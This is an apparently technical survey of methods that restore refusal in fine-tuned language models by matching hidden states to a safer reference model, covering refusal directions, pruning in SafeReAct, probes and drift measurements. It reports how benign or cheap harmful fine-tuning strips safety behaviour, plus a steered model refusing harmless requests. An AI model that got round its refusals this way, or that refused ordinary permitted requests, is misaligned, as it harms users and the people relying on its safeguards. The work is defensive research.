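# Restoring refusal by matching a language model's hidden states to earlier safe ones: methods and limits

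## Refusal, hidden states and the damage done by later training

Companies that release chat models usually train them to refuse harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb. Further training often weakens those refusals. After a firm tunes a released model on medical questions, or a laboratory trains it to write long chains of reasoning, the model can answer requests it used to refuse, even if the new training data contained nothing harmful.

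One family of remedies adjusts the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes in turning a prompt into an answer. These methods record the hidden states of a safer version of the model, usually on harmful prompts, and train the less safe version to produce similar ones. Researchers have tested them mostly on models of about 3 to 32 billion parameters with open weights, which anyone can download.

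### From a prompt to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector: a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta that many of the studies use. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in that model, and every layer adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step through layer $l$ as

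$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for the token at position $i$ as it enters the layer. Attention (Attn) brings in information from that token and the ones before it. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. The full equations also contain normalisation steps and a way of marking word order. A token's running vector at a given layer is its hidden state, also called an activation or an internal representation.

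Only at the end do hidden states turn into words. The model takes the final hidden state $h$ of the last token and multiplies it by a stored vector $w_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary. The result is a score, which Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, write as

$$\mathrm{Score}(t) = h^\top w_t, \qquad P(t) = \frac{e^{\mathrm{Score}(t)}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\mathrm{Score}(t')}}.$$

The second formula, the softmax, converts scores into probabilities. The gap between two tokens' scores determines their relative probability, so a token that scores 2 points more than another is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

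Chat software wraps the user's request in a template, which puts a few fixed tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer. At those positions the model has processed the whole request but has not yet produced any of its answer, so researchers who want to predict whether the model will refuse tend to examine the hidden states there.

### How safety training produces refusal

A model fresh from pretraining has learned to continue text but does not reliably decline requests, so developers train it to do so afterwards. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) names instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the two most common techniques at the time. Instruction tuning teaches the model to reproduce good answers to sample instructions, while RLHF uses people's judgements of competing answers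 to guide training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later and simpler related method, trains directly on pairs of a better and a worse answer. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), model providers typically apply RLHF or DPO before release to make their models refuse harmful requests.

The simplest form of safety training is to train the model on example refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took harmful prompts from a public dataset, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an explicit refusal to each, and trained two chat models on about 10,000 such examples. They then measured the harmful response rate, the share of harmful prompts for which another language model judged the answer unsafe. It fell from 6.2% to zero for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.3% to zero for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

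In terms of the formulas above, this training adjusts the weights until the final hidden state on a harmful prompt gives a higher score to the first token of "I cannot" than to the first token of "Sure, here is". Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the first few words determine much of the answer. This may also be a weakness, because safety training may mostly affect those early tokens and leave the rest of the model's behaviour largely unchanged. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* lists this among several explanations of the damage described next.

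### What further training does to refusal

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, even when the training data is harmless. They wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories drawn from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmful response rate is the share of answers that received the worst rating. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, raised its rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. One pass over Alpaca, a standard collection of everyday instructions and answers with no harmful content, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly, a similar collection, did somewhat less damage. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage.

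The models in that study are now old, but the effect also appears in a newer one. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 Alpaca examples for five passes, or 25 weight updates, and its harmful response rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. A version trained on 10,000 refusals went from 0% to 59.6%, and a version with 256 additional safety examples ended at 85.7%, worse than the model without them. However, the fine-tuning was rough and damaged more than refusal. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%.

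A gentler kind of training gives a different picture. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a small addition to it,

$$W' = W + BA^\top,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices with only $r$ columns each; $r$ is the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a rank of 16, the addition has about 131,000 trainable numbers against 16.8 million in the matrix itself, or less than 1%. LoRA is cheap, so a great many people fine-tune with it, and several of the repair methods use it to make their own changes. With LoRA, 100 Alpaca examples left Guo and colleagues' Llama model at 2.4%, slightly below where it began. At 5,000 examples the rate had climbed to 44.8%, while MMLU had slipped only to 65.3%. The Qwen model held up much better under the same treatment and reached 9.1%.

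How much refusal a model loses depends heavily on the model and on the subject matter of the training data. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) gave four models one pass of LoRA training on harmless data from up to five fields and averaged their refusal rates over seven benchmarks. Fifteen of the 16 resulting models refused less than before. Training on mathematics lowered the refusal rate by 0 to 5.6 percentage points, and training on Dolly lowered it by 26 to 44. Training on code lowered it by between 0.3 points, in Qwen3-4B, and 64.5 points, in Llama-3.2-3B.

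These results come from single runs of one training recipe, and refusal rates vary widely between benchmarks. The same medically tuned Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the prompts in one benchmark and 22.1% in another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study by the National Research Council Canada for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends repeated fine-tuning runs for this sort of reason. The direction of the effect looks solid, but any particular figure for its size is less trustworthy.

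It is less clear why fine-tuning weakens refusal. Qi and colleagues suggested catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones, or a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless. Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning suppresses refusal rather than erasing it.

One countermeasure is to mix refusals into the new training data. This helped only partly in Qi and colleagues' tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca, where 250 safety examples lowered the rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8% and 1,000 did no better. Guo and colleagues had more success repairing models afterwards, with ten safety examples returning their models trained on 100 examples to 0%. Training on written refusals can therefore work, but hidden-state matching does not always need written answers. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) count this as an advantage in *Finding and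 Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, because good safe answers in a model's own style are hard to produce. Hidden-state matching does need a safer model to copy from and some idea of which part of the hidden state to copy.

### The refusal direction

The best-known answer to the second need is the refusal direction. A hidden state is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction in that space can correspond to a property of the text or of the coming answer. To find one, researchers collect two sets of inputs, $D^+$ with the property and $D^-$ without it, average the hidden states of each set at a chosen layer and token position, and subtract:

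$$r = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x), \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

The scaled direction $\hat r$ has length one. The projection of a hidden state $h$ on it, $\hat r^\top h$, is a single number that measures how far $h$ extends along that direction.

Two constructions go by the same name. Arditi and colleagues contrast harmful prompts with harmless ones. They averaged the hidden states over 128 prompts of each kind, at every layer and every template token after the request, and took the differences between the averages as candidate vectors. They then picked the candidate that controlled refusal best on a separate set of prompts. This causal test is needed because a difference between harmful and harmless prompts might reflect only their subject matter. When they added the chosen vector to the hidden states of chat models, the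 models began to refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous.

The other construction compares refusals with harmful answers. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) averaged hidden states over the first 32 tokens of an answer and subtracted the mean for harmful answers from the mean for refusals. Both kinds of answer followed the same harmful prompts, so differences between prompts largely cancel out.

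The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts also depends on the token position. Chua and colleagues build on earlier work that found one direction at the last token of the request and another at the template tokens after it. They treat the first as a sign that the model has detected harm and the second as a sign that it is about to refuse. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers, where a prompt can activate one without the other.

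A model may have more than one direction for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 refusal directions built from different splits of the data. Steering a model along any of them produces refusals, but the usual type of refusal depends on the direction. A method that protects a single refusal direction therefore protects whichever one its designers extracted.

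### The matching loss and its four choices

With a reference model in hand, the common core of these methods fits in one line. Write $h_\theta^{(l,p)}(x)$ for the hidden state of the model in training, at layer $l$ and token position $p$ of input $x$, and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(l,p)}(x)$ for the same quantity in the reference model. The matching loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{match}}(\theta) = \sum_{l \in S} \; \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in D,\; p \in P(x)} \; d\Big(h_\theta^{(l,p)}(x),\; h_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(l,p)}(x)\Big),$$

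and training minimises it together with something that looks after ability, $L = L_{\mathrm{ability}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{match}}$, where the number $\lambda$ sets how much matching counts. If the method runs during fine-tuning, the ability term is the ordinary loss on the new task. If it repairs a finished model, the term is usually a retain loss, which keeps hidden states on ordinary task prompts close to what they were before the repair.

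To use this formula, a method must specify a reference model, the inputs $D$ and positions $P$, the set of layers $S$, and the distance $d$. The natural choice of reference is the model before fine-tuning, but this works only if that model refused reliably. Some reasoning models were trained from base models that never did, so for these, Li and colleagues' method, SafeReAct, uses a pruned copy of the reasoning model itself. The inputs can be harmful prompts, which target the behaviour at issue, or ordinary training examples, which avoid the need for harmful data. The layers can range from only the last one to all of them, and the distance determines which differences between hidden states count.

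Three distances cover most of the field:

$$d_{\mathrm{full}} = \lVert h_\theta - h_{\mathrm{ref}} \rVert^2, \qquad d_{\mathrm{dir}} = \big(\hat r^\top h_\theta - \hat r^\top h_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)^2, \qquad d_{\mathrm{sub}} = \lVert BB^\top (h_\theta - h_{\mathrm{ref}}) \rVert^2.$$

The first distance compares whole vectors, and the second compares only their projections on the refusal direction. The third counts only movement inside a refusal subspace spanned by the columns of $B$, which are perpendicular unit vectors. If $B$ has one column, the third distance reduces to the second, and if it has as many columns as the hidden state has entries, it becomes the first. Some methods leave out the square, which changes how much large gaps count but not which movements are penalized.

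Lu and colleagues compare whole vectors. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, use a single direction, and Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, a subspace. Their other choices differ as well:

| Method | Reference | Inputs and tokens | Layers | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Bottleneck Regularization (Lu and colleagues) | Safety-trained model before fine-tuning | Harmful prompts, last token | Final layer | Full vector |
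| SafeReAct (Li and colleagues) | Pruned copy of the same model | Harmful prompts | Every fifth layer | Full vector |
| ProCon (Du and colleagues) | Same model before fine-tuning | Training examples, answer tokens | All layers | Projection on refusal direction |
| RefusalGuard (Asif and Amiri) | Hidden state before the trained edit | Training examples, edited tokens | Edited layers | Projection on refusal subspace |

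The distance between a hidden state and its reference doesn't determine how much the projection on the refusal direction changes, as an example with two entries instead of thousands shows. Let the reference state on some harmful prompt be $(3,4)$ and the refusal direction be $(1,0)$, so that the first entry is the projection. If fine-tuning moves the state to $(3,9)$, the squared distance from the reference is $0^2 + 5^2 = 25$, but the projection is still 3. If fine-tuning moves the state to $(0,4)$ instead, the squared distance is only $3^2 + 0^2 = 9$, but the projection drops from 3 to 0 because the whole change lies along the refusal direction.

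A full-vector penalty is 25 for the first move and 9 for the second, so it more strongly discourages the move that caused no change along the refusal direction. A projection penalty is 0 for the first move and 9 for the second, so the model can change in every other respect without penalty while it learns its new task. On these numbers, the projection penalty looks better.

The projection penalty is better than the full-vector penalty only if the chosen direction captures everything that refusal depends on. Suppose the example describes the final layer, where the vector for a refusing first token is $(2,0)$ and the vector for a complying one is $(0,1)$. At the reference state $(3,4)$, the refusing token scores 6 and the complying token 4, so refusal is about seven times as likely. At $(3,9)$, the refusing token still scores 6, but the complying token scores 9 and is now about 20 times as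 likely. The model complies, yet the projection penalty is zero because the first entry hasn't changed. If the second entry had instead encoded something unrelated to refusal, such as the language of the answer, the same move would have done no harm, but the full-vector penalty would have been largest for it.

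## Measurements inside trained models: is refusal lost or suppressed?

Further training could weaken refusal by overwriting whatever in the model produces refusals, or by leaving that in place and strengthening something else that overrides it on harmful prompts. The difference matters most for hidden-state matching when no earlier version of the model refused reliably, because the target hidden states then have to come from the damaged model. That is possible only if the damaged model retains some usable capacity to refuse.

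### Different answers from the same weights

Experiments that leave the weights unchanged give the most direct evidence of suppression. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared Alibaba's Qwen3 models with their optional reasoning mode on and off. All four models gave harmful responses more often with reasoning on. The rate rose from 15.4% to 22.9% in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 7.6% to 23.1% in the 32-billion one. The weights are the same in both modes, so the larger model was evidently able to refuse many of the requests it answered after reasoning.

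Attention seems to be part of the mechanism. When reasoning is off, the chat template contains an empty slot where the reasoning would go. In the 4-billion-parameter model, Yan and colleagues found attention heads, mostly in the lower layers, that focus on this slot as the model begins its answer to a harmful prompt. Disabling these heads weakened the refusal signal in the hidden states more than disabling random heads did. Reasoning can therefore suppress refusal, but this doesn't show whether fine-tuning does the same, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

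Li and colleagues tried to bring refusals back with prompts alone in two models that had already been trained to reason, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. DeepSeek made both by distillation, training smaller models on long chains of reasoning from its large model R1. Li and colleagues added to the prompt either example refusals, a safety text optimised in advance, or a reminder to behave safely. The table gives harmful response rates on the prompt collection JailbreakBench and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

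| Addition to the prompt | Llama 8B, harmful answers | Llama 8B, GSM8K | Qwen 7B, harmful answers | Qwen 7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 88% | 45% | 92% |
| Example refusals | 17% | 77% | 23% | 81% |
| Optimised safety text | 19% | 81% | 29% | 87% |
| Reminder | 27% | 75% | 34% | 83% |

On a second collection, AdvBench, the example refusals lowered the rate from 29% to 1% in both models. Every addition also reduced GSM8K scores by 5 to 13 points.

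The results support a weaker claim than Li and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning training did not remove the models' safety mechanisms. A model that follows instructions well can decline because the prompt asks it to, or imitate the refusals it has just read, even if none of its earlier safety training remains. The drop in maths performance is also hard to interpret, because the comparison includes no neutral prompt of similar length.

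### Removing the weights used for reasoning

Li and colleagues took the drop in maths scores as a sign that reasoning masks safety. On this view, harmful prompts strongly activate the parts of the network that serve reasoning, which keeps the parts that serve refusal from taking effect. To test this, they pruned the reasoning parts (set them to zero) and checked whether refusals came back.

They chose what to prune with the Wanda score, a measure from earlier work on shrinking models. For the weight $W_{ij}$ that connects input feature $j$ to output $i$, the score is

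$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2,$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the summed squares of feature $j$ over all tokens in a dataset. A weight of 0.5 on an input with norm 10 scores 5, and so outranks a weight of 2 on an input with norm 1. Because the norm depends on the data, the same weight can rank high on maths problems and low on harmful prompts.

A weight that matters for reasoning may matter for everything else too, so Li and colleagues compared two rankings. They took the top 40% on S1K, a set of reasoning problems, and struck off everything in the top 30% on safety data built from AdvBench:

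$$S(p,q) = S_q^{\text{reasoning}} \setminus S_p^{\text{safety}}, \qquad p = 0.3,\; q = 0.4.$$

They then pruned what remained on the list. Harmful response rates fell clearly in both models, on both JailbreakBench and AdvBench. Pruning a random 20% of the network as a control hardly changed the rates. They interpreted these results as a full restoration of safe behaviour and as support for masking.

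The result does not establish masking, because the rule protects refusal by design. It keeps the weights most active on safety data and deletes weights that matter for reasoning, which would shift the balance towards refusal even if reasoning had never suppressed it. The random control does not rule this out, since it protected no safety weights and could damage refusal and compliance alike. It may also have pruned a different share of weights, because the rule prunes between 10% and 40% depending on how much the two rankings overlap. A closer control would prune random weights outside the protected set, or apply the same rule with an unrelated subject in place of reasoning.

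The two test sets were not independent of the method either. AdvBench supplied the safety data that determined which weights to keep, and Li and colleagues chose $p$ and $q$ based on how safe the pruned model was on JailbreakBench.

Work on models without safety training gives a further reason for caution. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, searched three pretrained-only models for refusal circuits, small sets of neurons that can produce refusals by themselves. They froze the weights and trained an on/off switch for every MLP neuron. The objective rewarded refusals from the neurons left on and harmful answers from the rest, and penalised large circuits. The circuits they found contain less than 1% of the candidate neurons.

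Before any intervention, these three models refused 16% to 48% of the harmful prompts in the BeaverTails dataset. They refused 100% when only the circuit's MLP neurons were active, and none when only the remaining neurons were active. A circuit that refused every request would also score 100% on harmful prompts, so these circuits may not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Still, a suitable search can find a circuit that reliably refuses harmful prompts in a model with no safety training. Finding one in a reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that reasoning training suppressed an earlier safety mechanism.

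Li and colleagues acknowledge that the distilled DeepSeek models had no safety-trained predecessor, so it's unclear what the earlier mechanism would be. Any ability the pruned models have to refuse probably comes from pretraining text or the distillation data.

The weaker finding may still be enough for repair, because SafeReAct can use a pruned copy that refuses as its reference whether or not those refusals were ever masked.

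### Reading harm and refusal from hidden states

Another way to study this question is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from a hidden state $h$. The prediction is usually $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$, where $w$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. If the probe predicts well on examples it was not trained on, the hidden state contains information about the property in a form that a linear classifier can use.

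Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used two probes before and after reasoning training in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. Yan and colleagues introduced the term reasoning-induced misalignment for cases in which stronger reasoning makes a model more responsive to harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues use it only when safety falls while scores on reasoning tests hold steady or rise. They used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. On 300 harmful prompts, the harmful response rate rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the smaller model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the larger.

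One probe distinguished these harmful prompts from 300 harmless Alpaca instructions with about 98% accuracy in both models, before and after the reasoning training. The other used the hidden state at the end of a harmful prompt to predict whether the model would refuse or comply. Before the training, its predictions from the middle and later layers were better than always guessing "refuse". Afterwards, they were no better than that at any layer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still detect harmful requests, but that this no longer leads them to refuse.

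This fits suppression better than wholesale loss, but the second probe is weaker evidence than Zhu and colleagues' word "collapse" suggests. The original 3-billion-parameter model refused about 274 of the 300 prompts, so always guessing "refuse" was right about 91% of the time, and the probe had only about 26 examples of compliance to learn from. The probe first beat that guess at layer 18, with 92.3% accuracy against 91.7%, a difference of about two prompts. Refusal itself didn't collapse either, since 75% to 80% of the prompts still drew no harmful answer after the training.

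The probe may also have failed because the decision now comes later. The original models never wrote out their reasoning between thinking tags, but after training they did so on 46% and 60% of the harmful prompts. In the smaller model, 41.7% of the answers with such reasoning were harmful, compared with 1.9% of those without. In the larger model, the figures were 39.2% and 4.2%. If a model chooses between refusing and complying while writing hundreds of words of reasoning, its hidden state before the first word can't be expected to reveal the outcome. The reasoning text also supports the claim that the models still recognize harmful requests, because in 67% of the harmful cases it explicitly mentions safety or ethics before the model goes on to help.

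The harm probe results show that information can be readable from a model's hidden states without driving its behaviour. The probe's accuracy stayed the same while the harmful response rate roughly doubled, so whatever it measures can't account for the change. Its task was also easy, because the two sets of prompts differ in subject and wording as well as in harmfulness. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B, where harmful and harmless inputs were clearly separable with reasoning on or off. Refusal and compliance were separable near the end of the template with reasoning off, but overlapped within the reasoning itself. A high probe score on harmful prompts is not evidence that a repair will work or that a model is safe.

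*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the connection between recognising harm and refusing is easy to break because it is weak to begin with, since safety training maps many different requests onto a few stock phrases. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for harmless prompts appeared in about 1% of answers. In a controlled test, a model learned to give one fixed refusal to harmful prompts within about 100 training steps, and learned an unrelated fixed sentence just as quickly. Both responses also generalised to harmful prompts outside the training set.

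Zhang and colleagues argue that a habit of this kind is as easy to overwrite as to learn. They propose training on varied answers that explain what is wrong with the particular request. On Mistral-7B, this worked best of nine kinds of safety answer, but continued fine-tuning still raised the harmful rate from 10.5% to 70.1%, so stock phrases can be only part of the explanation.

### Where fine-tuning moves the hidden states

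If recognition survives and refusal weakens, it would help to know which layers changed. Zhu and colleagues compared the hidden states before and after reasoning training with a similarity measure called centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Let $X$ be a table of hidden states from the original model at one layer, with one row per prompt, and $Y$ the same table from the fine-tuned model. After subtracting the average of each column,

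$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The value is 1 if the prompts keep the same arrangement relative to one another, and it falls towards 0 as that arrangement changes. Since fine-tuning changes hidden states on all kinds of prompts, Zhu and colleagues divided the change on harmful prompts by the change on harmless ones:

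$$r_{\mathrm{CKA}} = \frac{1 - \mathrm{CKA}_{\text{harmful}}}{1 - \mathrm{CKA}_{\text{harmless}}}.$$

At layer 23 of the 3-billion-parameter model, CKA was 0.819 on harmful prompts and 0.920 on harmless ones. The change, measured as 1 − CKA, was therefore about 2.3 times as large on harmful prompts ($0.181/0.080$). This ratio has a clear peak at layers 20 to 26. The last of the model's 36 layers changed far more, by 0.541 and 0.528, but nearly equally on both kinds of prompt. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the ratio peaks at layers 15 to 19, where it is 1.25 to 1.50.

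CKA ignores any rotation that affects all hidden states alike. After such a rotation it would still be 1, although a refusal direction extracted beforehand would now point the wrong way. Zhu and colleagues therefore also measured displacement along a fixed direction,

$$d_\ell = \big(h_{\text{after},\ell} - h_{\text{before},\ell}\big) \cdot \hat S_\ell,$$

where $\hat S_\ell$ points from compliance towards refusal at layer $\ell$. They obtained it from 520 harmful prompts, each paired once with a fixed refusal and once with a compliant reply. Negative displacement means movement away from refusal.

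In the 7-billion-parameter model, all the peak layers moved away from refusal, with an average shift of −7.08. In the 3-billion-parameter model, some layers moved towards refusal and others away from it, and the average shift was only −0.013, yet the harmful response rate doubled. The simple explanation that fine-tuning pushes hidden states away from refusal and so makes the model comply therefore fits only the 7-billion-parameter model.

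Across prompts, average displacement had a rank correlation with the change in the judge's harmfulness score of 0.475 in the smaller model and 0.277 in the larger, where 1 would mean that both quantities order the prompts identically. Zhu and colleagues interpret this to mean that prompts with a larger shift away from refusal became more harmful. Given their definition of displacement, a positive correlation fits this interpretation only if the change in score is the earlier score minus the later one. The correlations also cover only the 99 and 97 prompts, out of 300, whose score changed, so they cannot be used to tell whether equally large shifts occurred on prompts where the answer stayed safe.

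Zhu and colleagues trace the shift to a conflict between two directions in the original models. One separates refusal from compliance, and the other separates correct from incorrect solutions to reasoning problems. After correcting for correlations shared by all hidden states, they found a negative cosine between the two directions from layer 10 onward in the smaller model and from layer 4 onward in the larger. Moving hidden states towards better reasoning would then slightly reduce refusal. In the smaller model's peak layers, the average cosine was about −0.13, so the two directions are close to perpendicular there.

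### Settings where refusal did not weaken

The effect appeared in only two of the seven training runs that Zhu and colleagues report. GPQA, in the last column, is a test of graduate-level science.

| Model and training data | Harmful answers, before and after | GPQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, AM-DeepSeek | 10.0% → 20.3% | 29.7% → 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AM-DeepSeek | 13.3% → 25.3% | 33.3% → 35.7% |
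| Qwen2.5-3B, MetaMathQA | 10.0% → 12.7% | 29.7% → 24.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, AM-DeepSeek | 12.7% → 5.0% | 28.8% → 28.8% |
| Ministral 3 3B, AM-DeepSeek | 34.0% → 30.7% | 41.5% → 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AM-DeepSeek, first run | 7.0% → 6.3% | 38.4% → 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AM-DeepSeek, second run | 7.0% → 4.7% | 38.4% → 44.2% |

AM-DeepSeek is the reasoning collection from the main experiment. MetaMathQA contains step-by-step maths solutions without thinking tags. The runs on different model families also used different amounts of data, so they do not isolate the effect of the model.

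The 14-billion-parameter model was an exception. Its GPQA score rose by 6 to 8 points while its harmful response rate fell slightly, so better reasoning does not have to weaken refusal. The probe for refusal or compliance also stayed more accurate than guessing. Unlike the smaller models, this model almost never used the tagged reasoning of its training data, and did so on only one of the 300 harmful prompts. This agrees with the finding that the harm in the smaller models came mostly from answers with written-out reasoning.

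Yan and colleagues saw similarly uneven results. Training on GSM8K raised the harmful response rate in six of eight models, by as much as 14.2 points in Mixtral-8x7B, and left it almost unchanged or slightly lower in the other two. Training on the same kind of text with a copying task instead of reasoning had almost no effect. Training on solutions edited to include shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, raised the rate in all eight models, while training on solutions of similar length with such shortcuts removed lowered it in five.

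They also looked for neurons that serve both reasoning and safety. They wrote variants of harmful prompts that made a refusal more certain, then selected the MLP neurons whose activity rose most from the original to the variant. Zeroing these neurons raised the harmful response rate by 13.3 points on average, whereas zeroing an equal number of random neurons lowered it by 2.2 points. Maths accuracy fell by 18.2 points when the selected neurons were zeroed and by 7.3 points when the random ones were.

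Yan and colleagues infer that reasoning and safety compete for the same neurons. Overlap seems likely, but it doesn't establish competition. Neurons picked for large changes in activity may simply be important for many tasks, so removing them would damage both abilities. To track competition during training, they used the measure $2ab/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the fall in these neurons' activity on harmful prompts and $b$ is the growth in their activity on maths problems. The measure is large only if both $a$ and $b$ are. Over eight checkpoints of Qwen3-4B, it correlated with the change in harmful responses at 0.89. The average correlation over four models was 0.65, and growth on maths alone reached 0.54, so including the fall on harmful prompts improved the prediction only a little.

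If refusal and reasoning share neurons, removing reasoning neurons is a crude way to recover refusal. Matching hidden states may recover it with less harm to reasoning, because the optimiser is not limited to removing neurons.

### How stable is an earlier target?

Measurements taken during training show how quickly a reference goes out of date. Du and colleagues trained chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 for ten passes over a mixture of 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 Alpaca dialogues. At several checkpoints they extracted the refusal direction anew from malicious and harmless prompts and computed its cosine with the original direction:

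$$\cos\theta = \frac{r_{\text{original}} \cdot r_{\text{now}}}{\lVert r_{\text{original}} \rVert \, \lVert r_{\text{now}} \rVert}.$$

A cosine of 1 means no change in direction. In all three models, the cosine fell throughout training, most sharply during the first pass. The change grew with depth in the Llama models and was largest in the middle layers of Qwen2, but the deep layers of all three drifted strongly. In Llama 3, the average success rate across six sets of attacks rose from 5.7% to 71.3% over training. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no listed refusal phrase.

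This drift differs from the displacement that Zhu and colleagues measured. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector $c$ to every hidden state. The averages for malicious and harmless prompts both move by $c$, so their difference stays the same and the cosine remains 1. But every hidden state has moved by $c \cdot \hat r$ along the refusal direction, and the model may now behave differently. Conversely, the direction could turn while the model kept refusing using the new direction. Neither measurement can replace counting actual refusals.

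Drift that accompanies a loss of refusal may also be a side effect of training. Training changes many directions at once, and Du and colleagues did not track an unrelated direction for comparison. Their stronger evidence comes from an intervention in which a penalty held projections on the original direction in place, which reduced both the drift and the success of attacks.

The reference is a snapshot of a refusal mechanism that was already changing before the harmful fine-tuning or reasoning training began. Yu and colleagues tracked the refusal circuit of Llama-3-8B while they gave the pretrained model its first safety training. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. The overlap between successive checkpoints fell from 0.98 at the start to 0.78 after 20 checkpoints, and later circuits had an overlap of only about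 0.60 with the circuit from before safety training.

Some of this apparent change may come from the search. When Yu and colleagues ran it several times from scratch on a single checkpoint, the resulting circuits overlapped by 0.26 on average, though each could produce refusals. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.004, so the circuits share more neurons than chance would predict, but most of their neurons differ. Overlap between checkpoints was higher, but those searches started from the previous circuit, which favours overlap. It's therefore hard to tell whether the way the model refuses really changed or the search found a different one of several circuits that were present all along.

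This makes the choice of checkpoint for matching somewhat arbitrary, but matching can still work. Once a developer freezes a reference model, its hidden states on a given prompt stay fixed, whatever circuit produced them. The loss constrains those states but not which neurons the repaired model uses to produce them. A repaired model may therefore refuse as reliably as the reference without recovering the same circuit.

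## Repairing a finished model: SafeReAct

SafeReAct restores refusal in a model whose other training is complete. Li and colleagues developed it mainly for reasoning models with no earlier safe checkpoint, so it builds a reference model from the damaged model itself. In their tests, it removed nearly all harmful answers and only slightly reduced the models' skill at mathematics. It is somewhat unclear how well both results would hold in other settings, and less clear which part of the method produces them.

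### The training procedure

The reference is the pruned copy described above. It refuses more harmful requests than the original model, but it would probably be a poor replacement because it lacks many of the weights the original uses for reasoning. SafeReAct uses the copy only to produce target hidden states on harmful prompts, and trains the intact model to reproduce them.

The target also depends on a short piece of text. Whenever the pruned copy reads a harmful prompt, it also reads a reminder at the end: "Remember you should not generate any harmful or misleading content." The model in training reads the prompt alone. It therefore learns to process a bare request the way the pruned copy processes the same request with a warning attached. If $x$ is the harmful prompt, $s$ the reminder and $S$ the set of chosen layers, the matching loss is

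$$L_{\mathrm{match}} = \sum_{l \in S} \big\lVert H_\theta^{(l)}(x) - H_{\mathrm{pruned}}^{(l)}(x + s) \big\rVert_F,$$

where $H^{(l)}$ is a table of hidden states at layer $l$ with one row per token, and $x + s$ means the two texts joined together.

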